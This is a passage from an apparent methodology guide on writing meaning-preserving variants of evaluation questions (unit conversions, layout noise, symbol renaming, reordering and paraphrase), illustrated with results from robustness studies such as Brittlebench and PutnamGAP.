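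A scorer can also be too lenient. If it checks only the format, it will pass "3630 meters" even if the value is wrong. The normaliser has to accept every reasonable way of writing the right value and then compare the values exactly. Before running any model, an evaluator can write the right answers in every notation that appears in the questions and confirm that the normaliser accepts them all.

Atta-Duncan also tested whether disagreement between forms could warn of a wrong answer when there is no answer key. Each system answered 120 problems in three numerical forms, under two sampling settings. The three answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the answer chosen from them was wrong in only one of the 122. With the original wording and two paraphrases, the answers disagreed in 15 cases, and the chosen answer was right each time. In this sample, disagreement showed sensitivity to form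 but rarely meant that the chosen answer was wrong. The systems made too few errors on these problems for the experiment to show which method is better.

### Rounding, precision and scale

Exact conversions outside the metric system are often awkward. A mile is exactly 1.609344 kilometres, so 70 miles per hour is 112.65408 kilometres per hour, which is too precise for an ordinary question. Rounding it to 113 can change the answer. For example, a car travelling at exactly the speed limit of 70 miles per hour would be breaking that limit if its speed were rounded to 113 kilometres per hour. It is safer to choose starting values that convert neatly, such as 10 inches (exactly 25.4 centimetres), or to have code confirm that rounding changes neither the answer nor any comparison it depends on.

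Close comparisons are hard for models even without rounding. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model became less accurate as the two quantities got closer together. The model also tended to do better with "centimeter" than with "cm", though not in every setting. If a variant changes metres to centimetres and also abbreviates the unit, the evaluator can't tell which change caused a flip.

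An exact conversion can still change the precision a reader infers. "2 m" may mean a length measured to the nearest metre, while "200 cm" suggests a measurement to the nearest centimetre. This makes no difference to a sum about boards, where every number is exact, but the two forms aren't equivalent in a question about measurement error or significant figures. The contract can either declare all quantities exact or require the variant to keep the same precision, for example by writing 2.00 m for a length of 200 cm measured to the nearest centimetre.

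A single conversion factor isn't always enough. There are 100 centimetres in a metre but 10,000 square centimetres in a square metre. Temperature is harder to convert because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zeros. A reading of 10 °C is 50 °F (multiply by 9/5 and add 32), but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F, because the 32 cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. A program that converts every "10 °C" to "50 °F" would turn "the temperature rose by 10 °C" into a rise of 50 °F instead of 18 °F. Conversion also doesn't preserve ratios between readings. As numbers, 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but 68 °F is not twice 50 °F. The eligibility condition should therefore distinguish readings from differences and exclude questions about ratios or percentage changes in temperature.

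Currencies have no fixed conversion factor, because exchange rates change. Stating a rate in the question makes the conversion exact, but it also adds a step that the original didn't have.

### The unit requested in the answer

Atta-Duncan converted the quantities in the problem but kept the requested unit, so the expected answer stayed the same. If the requested unit changes too, the expected answer has to change by a known factor. If the question doesn't request a unit, "3,630 centimetres" and "36.3 metres" are both right, so the normaliser has to accept either.

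*Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a study of how models respond to errors planted in their chain of reasoning, advises caution about its own results on units because many of its questions didn't specify the unit of the answer. The models also tended to miss planted unit errors, whereas they often checked their work or backtracked after arithmetic errors.

Changing the requested unit can make a question harder. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked models for facts such as food prices, distances between cities and GDP per person. To give a price per pound in a country that sells food by the kilogram, a model may have to recall the price per kilogram, recall the conversion factor and calculate the answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 for prices per kilogram and 29 for prices per pound, where 100 is exact. For the largest models, alternative units and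 currencies lowered scores by 29% to 73%. Asking these models to explain first reduced the loss to under 10%, and eliminated it for currency, but took roughly three to four times as much compute. This suggests that the large models could mostly recall the facts and the conversions but couldn't reliably combine them in a one-line answer.

In a table, the unit may appear far from the number. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes unit conversion among 12 spreadsheet changes that should not affect the answer, and its rule changes the values and the unit label together. If a column is converted to grams but its heading still reads "kg", a model that reads the table correctly will be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If a limit in the question, such as "parcels over 5 kg", is converted, its number and unit also need to change together.

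### Units and formats that suggest a country

When Bui and colleagues let models choose the unit, the models always used kilometres for distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and used miles for distances between American cities 73% of the time. A unit may also suggest a country. "How old must I be to buy a 12-ounce bottle of beer?" sounds American, and the answer in the United States is 21. If the size is changed to 355 millilitres, the question could come from many countries where the answer is 18. The volume doesn't affect the answer, but the unit hints at which country's law applies. Such an item should name the country or be left out of the family. Some unit names also stand for different amounts in different places. A gallon is about 3.8 litres in the United States and about 4.5 in Britain.

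Countries also punctuate numbers differently: 922,436.38 in the United States is 922.436,38 in much of Europe. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic expressions in six such formats. When models had to answer in the same format as the question, they did worst on the one that swaps the point and comma.

One expression in that format is 922.436,38 + 4.359. The first number shows that the point separates thousands, so the second must be 4,359. Without such a clue, "4.359 + 1.250" could equal 5,609 or 5.609. Reddy and colleagues dropped 55 expressions because their numbers didn't fit one format consistently. An eligibility condition could require at least one number that makes the convention clear, or the prompt could state the convention.

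Stating the required format seems to help. In Reddy and colleagues' statistical model, requiring an answer in the question's format, instead of accepting any format, cut the odds of a correct answer to about 45% of their original level. Naming the separators in the prompt roughly doubled those odds, to 93% of the original level, and two worked examples raised them to more than five times the original level. Reddy and colleagues describe the effect of naming the separators as negligible, but they seem to be comparing it with the easier task in which any format counted. They also recorded correct values in the wrong format separately, so a reader can distinguish formatting mistakes from arithmetic mistakes.

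They also tested digits from 20 other scripts, such as १७२९ for 1,729 in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Putting these digits into English prompts lowered the average accuracy of four large models by about 66% to 87%, although the models could translate most of these digits correctly. The models did much better when the whole prompt was in a language that uses the script. An English sentence with Devanagari digits preserves every value, but few people write that way, so failures on it are weak evidence about how well a model would serve someone writing in Hindi.

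## Changing layout, renaming symbols and reordering material

Layout changes, renamings and reorderings leave the numbers and most of the words alone, whereas a unit conversion has to change the number to keep a length the same. But they preserve meaning only if the feature they change (spacing, names or sentence order) carries no information. This is usually true, and the eligibility condition has to exclude the cases where it isn't.

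### Layout and typing noise

The rule for a layout change is to alter the spacing, list markers, capitals or padding (extra characters at the start and end of a prompt) while keeping the words, numbers and symbols in the same order. In ordinary prose, an extra space means nothing. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong to a loop:

```
total = 0
for n in [1, 2, 3]:
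    total = total + n
print(total)
```

This program prints 6. If a transformation adds four spaces before `print`, that instruction becomes part of the loop and the program prints 1, 3 and 6. The correct answer to "What does this program print?" changes, although every visible character is the same.

Other layout changes have similar exceptions:

| Change | Where it is safe | Where it changes the question |
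|---|---|---|
| More or fewer spaces | Ordinary prose | A plain-text table in which a gap marks an empty cell |
| Different list markers | A list that nothing refers to by number | "What happens in step 3?", once bullets have replaced the numbers |
| Padding | A prompt that doesn't ask about its own text | "How many characters are in this message?" |
| Different capitals | Words that mean the same in either case | 5 mW (milliwatts) → 5 MW (megawatts), a billion times as much |
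| Typos | Words that a reader can restore from the context | "What is the capital of Iran?" → "What is the capital of Iraq?" |

Transformations also need to leave instructions about the answer's format unchanged. Suppose a prompt asks for the answer between two tags, and a transformation puts spaces inside the tags. A model may copy the altered tags, and a normaliser that looks for the original ones will then reject a correct answer.

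Typos differ from the other changes because they damage the text. "Waht is the captial of Iran?" isn't exactly equivalent to the correct version, but a reader can recover the meaning and would give the same answer. If one wrong letter turns Iran into Iraq, though, the reader can't tell that anything is wrong. A typo rule should therefore leave names, numbers, formulas, units and words such as "not" unchanged, and it should reject any typo that produces another real word.

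Deleting small common words is even riskier. "The price rose by 5 pounds" and "The price rose to 5 pounds" both become "price rose 5 pounds", so a reader can't tell which was the original.

### Evidence from Brittlebench

Sclar and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the capitals, spaces or separators in a prompt could greatly change a model's score. In the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues test a wider range of changes on later models. They use six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logic). For two of the models, they add HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

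The word-level changes are typos, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words. The padding consists of quotation marks, spaces or new lines. A third group adds context, such as a persona or an emotional plea. (Paraphrases form a fourth group, which did less harm to most models.) The table gives the average score on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the percentage points lost under the most damaging change in each group, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

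| Model | Original score | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 |
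| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 |

Because these are the worst results in each group, they overstate the typical effect. Averaged over all six word-level changes, the loss is about 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. The comparison between the two models is also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% intervals for the largest loss overlapped, running from 4.22 to 10.12 for Claude and from 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5.

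GPT-5's performance fell most with typos. The typo rule is severe, with a 50% chance of a typo for each word and a 50% chance for each character. Hardly anyone types that badly, so the result is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of everyday performance.

Claude's largest loss, 6.49 points, came from runs of extra spaces, but the rule for adding them isn't clear. The paper says in one place that spaces are added between words, but its list of settings gives a 10% chance of adding 1 to 10 spaces after a character. If that applies to every character, it will also split words and numbers, so 125 could become "12    5". A reader might well take that for two numbers, and part of the loss would then come from altered questions.

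Padding mostly affected the open-weight models, and quotation marks usually lowered scores the most. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 78.50 to 62.03, and from 76.72 to 49.38 when the prompt included worked examples. Quotation marks also carry meaning, since they normally show that the writer is quoting a question rather than asking it. Claude's score rose slightly, from 78.64 to 80.10, when the padding was spaces.

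Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67 with quotation marks and worked examples. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so many of its outputs probably lacked an answer in the only format Romanou and colleagues accepted, a letter inside a particular tag. Part of the drop may therefore come from the scoring, as with Atta-Duncan's scientific notation.

Word-level noise had an even more extreme effect on HumanEval, reducing Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20 to 0.92 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56 to 1.83. The models had copied the noise into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python can't run. Romanou and colleagues point out that this breaks the code but not necessarily the reasoning behind it. HumanEval's prompts contain the opening of a Python function, so a rule for splitting words in prose shouldn't apply to the whole prompt.

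Asking Claude to reason step by step helped a little, reducing its average loss under three kinds of word-level noise from 2.79 to 2.38 points. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than either change did alone.

### Rankings, flips and newer models

The finding that a single change alters the ranking in 63% of cases comes only from the six open-weight models. The figure measures how often the order changed, not by how much. Any swap between two models counts, including one between the two larger Llama models, which started less than two points apart on average.

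Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better shows the size of the change. Without worked examples, it was about 0.91 for spaces around punctuation but only 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for padding with new lines. Some layout changes may therefore reorder a leaderboard much more than others.

A stable average can also hide many changed answers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 text changes and gives preliminary results on ARC, where Tran changed only the question, not the options. Swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy nearly unchanged, yet about fifty answers per model changed, because about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Even a doubled space made some right answers wrong. An evaluator should report how many answers change in each direction as well as the net loss in accuracy.

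Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and there is some evidence that frontier models can do better. The current version of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) cites Golikov and colleagues (2026), who applied 13 rule-based text changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found frontier models largely resilient. This doesn't contradict the Brittlebench result, because competition problems are a narrow test and models usually reason at length on them, whereas GPT-5's reasoning was set to a minimum in Brittlebench.

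### Renaming symbols

To rename a symbol safely, an evaluator replaces every occurrence of the old name with the same new name and checks that the new name isn't already in use. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) states this condition formally. Let A | X be the plausibility of statement A given information X, and let A[s/t] be A with every symbol s replaced by t. If t occurs in neither A nor X, then

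A | X = A[s/t] | X[s/t].

The argument has three steps. First, we add a definition saying that t means the same as s. Because t is new, this adds no information about anything else. Second, we use the definition to replace s with t in both A and X. Third, we delete the definition, since s no longer appears anywhere else. If t already had a meaning, the first step would fail, because "t means the same as s" would be a substantive claim that two things are identical.

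Renaming a variable can change a statement's meaning if the new name is already in use. For whole numbers, the statement "there is a y greater than x" is true whatever x is. Renaming y to z gives "there is a z greater than x", which means the same. But renaming y to x gives "there is an x greater than x", which is false. Logicians call this *variable capture*, because the phrase "there is an x" has captured an x that used to refer to something else.

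Swapping two names requires a temporary third name. If a program tries to swap x and y in x − y by first changing x to y, it gets y − y, and changing y to x then gives x − x. With a temporary name t, the expression changes from x − y to t − y, then to t − x, and finally to y − x.

Some names carry information by convention. In most mathematical problems, π and e are particular numbers, and renaming them would turn constants into unknowns. Other conventions are weaker but still affect the answer. "Find the smallest n for which 2^n is at least 1,000" normally calls for a whole number, so the answer is 10. With x instead of n, a reader could reasonably answer 9.97. The eligibility condition should require the problem to state any such restriction ("where n is a whole number"), so that it still applies after the renaming.

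### PutnamGAP

Hao and colleagues renamed symbols in all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Their dataset, PutnamGAP, contains four renamed versions of each problem. A language model proposed the new names, and code rejected any that were already in use. They left the constants π and e unchanged.

One problem concerns a buoy whose volume is V = (5/3)πr²h. The four versions changed its symbols as follows:

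| Type of name | V (volume) | r (radius) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp |

All four pass the formal test for renaming. The misleading version is still a doubtful variant, because the problem also involves a real surface area, which is fixed, and a careful reader could confuse the two. An evaluator might want to know whether misleading names affect a model, but should report those results separately from the results for neutral names. The names in this example are also all much longer than the original letters, so changing r to another single letter, such as u, would be a purer test of renaming.

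Across the 18 models that Hao and colleagues tested, descriptive names made no clear difference to accuracy, and the other three types of name lowered it slightly. The median loss was 2.1 percentage points for the type the paper calls strongest. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.3 points on a fifth version of each problem, which kept the method of proof but changed the question and its answer. OpenAI's o3, for example, fell from 51.5% to 38.6%. Like GSM-Symbolic's variants with changed numbers, this version changes the answer, so it doesn't belong in an invariance set.

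Renaming looks much more harmful by a second measure. Hao and colleagues also took the problems a model had solved in their original form and calculated what share it missed after renaming. The median was 40%. This is compatible with a small loss of accuracy only if the models also solved many renamed problems whose originals they had missed. For instance, a model that solved 50 of 100 original problems and missed 40% of those after renaming would still solve 30. To solve 48 in total, it would have to solve 18 that it had missed before.

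So many flips in both directions suggest that chance played a part. Each model had one attempt at each form, and on problems this hard, two attempts at the same form could also give different results. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by sending the original again, as *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* does with its "identity" transformation. Only flips beyond that rate are evidence that the new names mattered.

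Hao and colleagues' follow-up doesn't settle why the model fails after renaming. They took problems that a model had solved in the original form but failed after renaming, and gave the model the beginning of a correct solution. An expert's opening helped significantly, but the opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the names updated, didn't. If unfamiliar names were the main difficulty, one might expect an opening that already used them correctly to help. However, both openings stopped at the first equation, which may be too early to make much difference.

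### Names in computer code

Renaming a variable in a program also requires changing every reference to it. For example, a Python function `area` may have parameters `width` and `height`, and another part of the program may call it with `area(width=3, height=4)`. If a tool renames `width` in the definition but not in the call, the program fails. Names that belong to a library, such as Python's `print`, must stay the same, and so must names that other programs rely on.

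Whether a name carries relevant information depends on the task. If a function named `is_prime` is renamed `f1`, the question "What does this function return for 7?" has the same answer, because the code determines the result. "What is this function for?" becomes harder, because the name was part of the evidence. If the code has a bug and returns true for 9, the name may be the only sign of what the programmer intended. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removes meaningful names while keeping the program's behaviour fixed, to measure how much a model's grasp of a program's purpose depends on the names.

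*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) separates misleading names from uninformative ones, because a misleading name can give a reader a confident but mistaken idea of what the code does. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it had to make deliberately obscured code readable again. The paper also cites earlier work on older code models, in which misleading or shuffled names did more harm than random strings. A contract that specifies only "rename the variables" would allow any of these kinds of names.

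### Faulty equivalences in published code tests

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that published code transformations do not reliably preserve a program's behaviour, even though programs have exact rules. They collected 94 transformations from 28 publications that presented them as behaviour-preserving. Renaming variables was the most common, appearing in 25 of the publications. They then used code shared by four of the publications to run 39 transformations on functions from open-source C and C++ projects, and inspected up to 20 results for each.

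In 23 of the 39 cases, the transformation changed what at least one function did. The other 16 passed, but Hort and colleagues note that a more extensive check might find faults in those too.

Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop, one of the more popular transformations in their collection, shows how easily this can happen. In C, a `for` loop updates its counter automatically after each round. A simple converter moves the update to the end of the loop's body. If the body contains `continue`, an instruction to skip to the next round, the `while` version skips the update too and may run forever. The conversion works on most loops, so a few successful examples wouldn't reveal the fault.

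Whether other entries preserve meaning depends on what counts as behaviour. Five publications added a print statement, which doesn't affect the returned value but changes what the program prints. The original and changed programs therefore aren't equivalent if the question is about output.

Hort and colleagues tested two small models, trained to detect vulnerable code, on the 16 transformations that had passed. The predictions changed in 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected if each prediction were a coin toss. Both models were only about 64% accurate to begin with, so this result is weak evidence about current general-purpose models.

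Collections of program pairs have errors too. EqBench is a public dataset for tools that check whether two programs are equivalent, and its C section lists 147 pairs as equivalent and 125 as different. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the 147 pairs (about 6%) are not equivalent. A model that correctly judged one of those nine pairs to be different would be marked wrong. The paper's basic check reached a verdict on only 70 of the 272 pairs, so more may be mislabelled.

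The word "equivalent" also needs a definition here. Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- *Full equivalence* means that two programs finish on the same inputs and always give the same outputs.
- *Partial equivalence* requires the same outputs only for inputs on which the older program finishes.
- *Conditional equivalence* requires them only where the older program already behaved correctly in some specified respect, so the newer one may fix its bugs.

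EqBench labels one pair, triangularMod, as different, but the two versions agree on every input for which the older one finishes. Whether this label is correct depends on the evaluator's definition of equivalence.

Some meaning-preserving rewrites can also help models fix bugs, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) found. In one case, moving a long condition into a separate variable allowed the model RepairLlama to fix the bug by negating that variable, although it had struggled with the original code.

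### Reordering material

A reordering rule moves whole units, such as sentences, options or terms, without rewriting them. It is safe only when no unit depends on its position or on what comes before it.

| Material | May move | Must stay |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Facts that each make sense alone | Sentences with "the former", "this" or a pronoun that refers back |
| Answer options | Options that stand alone | "All of the above" |
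| Events | Events that each have a date | Events whose order only the story gives |
| Terms in a formula | Numbers in a sum or product | Either side of a subtraction, a division or a power |
| Structured data | Named fields in a record | Entries in a ranked list |

Dependent statements can be hard to spot, because the reordered text often makes sense on its own. "Tom has 5 apples. He eats 2. He buys twice as many as he now has" leaves Tom with 9 apples, because he has 3 left when he buys 6 more. Swapping the last two sentences leaves him with 13, because he buys 10 while he still has 5 and then eats 2.

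Operations that commute in mathematics may not commute in code. In Python, the condition `x != 0 and 10 / x > 1` is safe when x is 0, because Python stops evaluating it after the first part. If the two parts are swapped, Python tries to divide by zero. Sums of decimals can also depend on order. Python gives 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, which matters if the question asks for the exact output.

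It is better to move the sentences with code than to ask a language model to restructure the problem. In one of Tran's examples, a language model restructured "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the language model that Tran used as a judge accepted the two as having the same meaning.

Even when premises are independent, their order affects models. For example, these three premises imply in any order that the gate closes: the alarm rings; if the alarm rings, the guard wakes; if the guard wakes, the gate closes. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that premise order significantly affected the models of the time, and that the effect grew with the number of premises. The models did best when the premises followed the steps of the deduction, so that each conclusion could be drawn on reading the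 next sentence. People prefer that order too, but it makes little difference to their accuracy on simple problems of this kind.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* reorders only independent facts and reports that DeepSeek-R1 was sensitive to the change. The evidence is weak because the study had only 19 problems and scored each answer by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. A correct answer with a different explanation could receive a lower score.

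Because some orders are harder than others, the contract should list the ones used in the test. Three premises have only 6 possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800, which is too many to test. A small set could include the order in which the deduction uses the premises, its reverse and a few fixed random orders. Reporting the results for each order separately would show whether a model has trouble with reordering in general or only with premises that appear before they are useful.

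## Writing paraphrases without changing the question

Paraphrasing is the hardest kind of transformation to get right because, unlike a unit conversion or a renaming, it has no exact rule that guarantees the meaning stays the same. Someone has to read both versions and compare what they mean.

Whether two words are synonyms depends on the words around them. "Big" and "large" are interchangeable in "a big house", but "a big sister" means an older sister and "a large sister" doesn't. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that linguists accept approximate equivalence, because strict logical equivalence would exclude much of what people call paraphrase. In a test, an approximate paraphrase is safe only if the remaining difference in meaning can't affect the answer.

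### How the meaning drifts

A *near-paraphrase* is a rewording that seems equivalent but changes, adds or settles part of the meaning. One way to expose it is to find a situation in which the two versions have different right answers:

| What changes | Original | Near-paraphrase | A situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier scope | Is there a key that opens every door? | Does every door have a key that opens it? | Three doors, each with its own key: no, then yes |
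| "If" becomes "if and only if" | The alarm sounds if the door opens. | The alarm sounds if and only if the door opens. | Smoke sets it off too: true, then false |
| Direction of a relation | Which team did Leeds beat? | Which team was Leeds beaten by? | Leeds beat York: York, then none |
| Domain | Is n² at least n for every whole number n? | Is n² at least n for every number n? | n = 1/2 gives 1/4: yes, then no |
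| Strength of a rule | Must visitors wear a helmet? | Should visitors wear a helmet? | The site only recommends helmets: no, then yes |
| Presupposition | Is the shop closed? | Is the shop still closed? | It closed a minute ago: yes, then "it has only just closed" |
| Technical sense | Was the difference significant? (in a statistics exam) | Was the difference important? | A huge trial finds a tiny but reliable effect: yes, then no |
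| Comparison | Ben is four times as old as Mia. | Ben is four times older than Mia. | Read strictly, the second makes Ben five times Mia's age |

The last pair follows a problem in MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark that Thomas and Thomas examined. Many people use the two phrases interchangeably, and the models still gave the expected answer. Another MathCheck paraphrase is harder to excuse. The original problem gives Alex's weight as 2 less than 4 times Grace's, which is 498 if Grace weighs 125. The paraphrase gives it as "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace", which Thomas and Thomas read as 998.

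Telling a model to preserve the meaning doesn't prevent such errors. Thomas and Thomas instructed GPT-4o to keep the exact logical content and truth value of each theorem, and still found three types of error in its rewordings:

- *Biconditional overreach* turns "if" into "if and only if". One theorem states that a number which divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.
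- *Passive-voice inversion* changes a relation while changing the grammar. The theorem that zero divides a number if and only if that number is zero became "a natural number is divided by zero iff it is zero".
- *Type-context stripping* removes the kind of number or structure that the theorem is about. This is how the theorem about the square of an absolute value came to cover imaginary numbers.

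An eligibility condition restricting the connective family to theorems stated with "if and only if" would have prevented the overreach by excluding the theorem about sums.

The passive paraphrase is wrong because it loses the technical sense of "divides". GPT-4o formed the passive correctly, but in number theory "zero divides n" means that n is a multiple of zero, while "n is divided by zero" describes a calculation that has no result. Thomas and Thomas suggest using "is a multiple of zero" instead.

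The word "modulus" caused a similar problem. GPT-4o reworded a theorem about remainders as "Does every natural number have a modulus of zero when divided by itself?" In mathematics, "modulus" normally means an absolute value or the number one divides by, not the remainder, so Claude Sonnet's answer of "no" is defensible. But Claude Sonnet also answered "false" when asked, in standard wording, whether n modulo n equals zero, so the odd use of "modulus" can't be the whole explanation.

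Some paraphrases are wrong under only one reading. GPT-4o replaced "if" with "precisely when" in the theorem that s is a subset of u if s is a subset of t and t is a subset of u. Thomas and Thomas count this as an error because a suitable t might not exist, but one always does, since t can be s. The paraphrase is ambiguous, because it is false if t is a particular set chosen in advance but true if it only requires that some suitable t exist.

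### When the original is ambiguous

Sometimes the canonical item is itself ambiguous. The answer to "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" could be 4, by subtraction, or 3, by counting Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Rewording it as "How many days after Monday is Friday?" allows only 4, while "How many whole days separate Monday from Friday?" allows only 3. Each paraphrase narrows the question to one reading, so a model that answers 3 to the original and 4 to the first paraphrase may be right both times.

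The answer to one of Thomas and Thomas's items depends on the definition of square root: "Is it true that the square root of any real number is always nonnegative?" The answer is yes under Lean's convention that the square root of a negative number is 0. In school mathematics, negative numbers have no real square root, so the question includes square roots that don't exist. If complex numbers count, the square root of −1 is i, and the answer is no.

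Claude Sonnet answered "true" to this wording and to one with "greater than or equal to zero", but "false" when asked whether 0 is less than or equal to the root. Thomas and Thomas attribute the change to which side of the comparison comes first. That may be right, but all three wordings are ambiguous, and the model may have switched from one reading to another. The item matters because the family is small. On the full set of 103 theorems, Claude Sonnet failed 8.3% of the comparison rewordings, or 2 of 24.

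The simplest fix is to reword the question so that it has only one reading before writing any variants, for example by asking about "every real number that is not negative". The reworded question is a new canonical item, so its scores are not comparable with published scores for the old one. An evaluator who wants to study ambiguity itself can keep the original, but then every variant must allow the same readings and the answer key must accept the correct answer under each. If neither approach works for an item, the evaluator should leave it out of the paraphrase family.

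### Comparing drafts claim by claim

The following procedure makes the comparison explicit enough for a second person to repeat:

1. *Fix what may vary.* List the words and structures that a rewording may change and those that it must keep. The second list normally includes names, numbers, units, technical terms, negations and words such as "every", "only" and "must".
2. *Draft.* Write more versions than the test needs, because some will fail.
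3. *Compare.* List what the original states, what it takes for granted and what it asks. Do the same for the draft, and match the two lists in both directions, so that additions show up as well as omissions. Then look for a situation in which the right answers would differ.
4. *Decide.* Accept the draft if the lists match. Repair a small fault and compare again, since a repair can introduce a new fault. Reject a draft that can't be repaired simply or that two careful readers understand differently. If a small change has produced a new and definite answer, keep the draft as a meaning-changing control.

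Suppose the canonical item is: "A car park charges £2 an hour, but drivers with a permit park free on weekdays. Lena has a permit and parks there for three hours on a Tuesday. How much does she pay?" The answer is £0. The first sentence makes three claims: the hourly price is £2, the exemption covers permit holders, and it applies on weekdays. Four drafts of that sentence lead to four decisions:

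| Draft | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Parking costs £2 an hour, but permit holders pay nothing on weekdays." | All three claims match | Accept |
| "Parking costs £2 an hour, but permit holders pay nothing." | The limit to weekdays is missing | Repair by restoring "on weekdays" |
| "Parking costs £2 an hour, but permit holders pay less on weekdays." | "Free" has become "cheaper", so the question has no definite answer | Reject, because a repair would only reproduce the first draft |
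| "Parking costs £2 an hour, but permit holders pay nothing at weekends." | The exemption no longer covers Tuesday, so Lena pays £6 | Keep as a control, with £6 in the answer key |

The second draft would satisfy a contract that requires only the same answer, because Lena still pays nothing. But the reader no longer has to notice that Tuesday is a weekday.

The evaluator should decide which paraphrases to keep before running any model. Discarding the ones that models get wrong would also discard genuine failures, which the test is meant to find.

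### Where paraphrases come from

**Linguistic rules** give the most control over what changes. Kostić and colleagues used eight rules for rearranging sentences. One turns "That the bridge fell surprised nobody" into "It surprised nobody that the bridge fell", and another "gave the committee a report" into "gave a report to the committee". The rules determine only whether a change is possible. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the new sentences, so it could still introduce errors. Rules also favour sentences that fit them, and they can produce stiff English. In the question about Maslow, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" became "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?", which is grammatical but an unlikely way to ask.

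**Free rewriting by a model** takes little work and is usually fluent, but it gives the evaluator less control. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They instructed it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, and complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". The last instruction is risky for HellaSwag, one of the six, in which a model must choose the best continuation of a short text. If the text stops mid-sentence, completing it could supply part of the answer or rule out the right option.

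**Rewriting grounded in user behaviour** tries to reproduce how real users phrase requests. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that unconstrained paraphrasing can miss the linguistic and demographic factors that shape what users write. Their framework, AUGMENT, generates paraphrases under linguistic rules and checks whether each one follows the instruction, has a similar meaning to the original and is realistic. On MMLU and on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, they report that these controlled paraphrases revealed weaknesses that unconstrained ones had hidden.

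However, making a paraphrase more realistic can change the question. Someone who writes "my nan's tablets" reveals something about where the user comes from and whose medicine it is. These details don't matter in an arithmetic question, but they may change the best answer to a medical one.

**Human writers** can use their knowledge of the subject and don't share one model's habits of style. But they are slow and expensive, and they may add assumptions or drop conditions just as a model does, so their drafts need the same comparison. Writers who see the original sentence tend to stay close to it. Showing them only a description of the situation will probably produce more variety, but also more changes in meaning.

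### Large losses from synonyms, small losses from free paraphrase

Two studies of paraphrase seem to disagree. In Kostić and colleagues' study, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.72 points on average. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question: one changing vocabulary, one changing syntax and one without restrictions. Averaged across their six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.38 points on the type of paraphrase that harmed it most, and none of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.18. Llama 3.1 8B's score did not fall with any of the three types, and rose about 3 points with one of them. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was the exception and lost 5.66 points.

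The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because some models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU with the synonyms and 0.88 points with the worst of GPT-4o's paraphrases. (The second figure is an average over six benchmarks, so the comparison is rough.)

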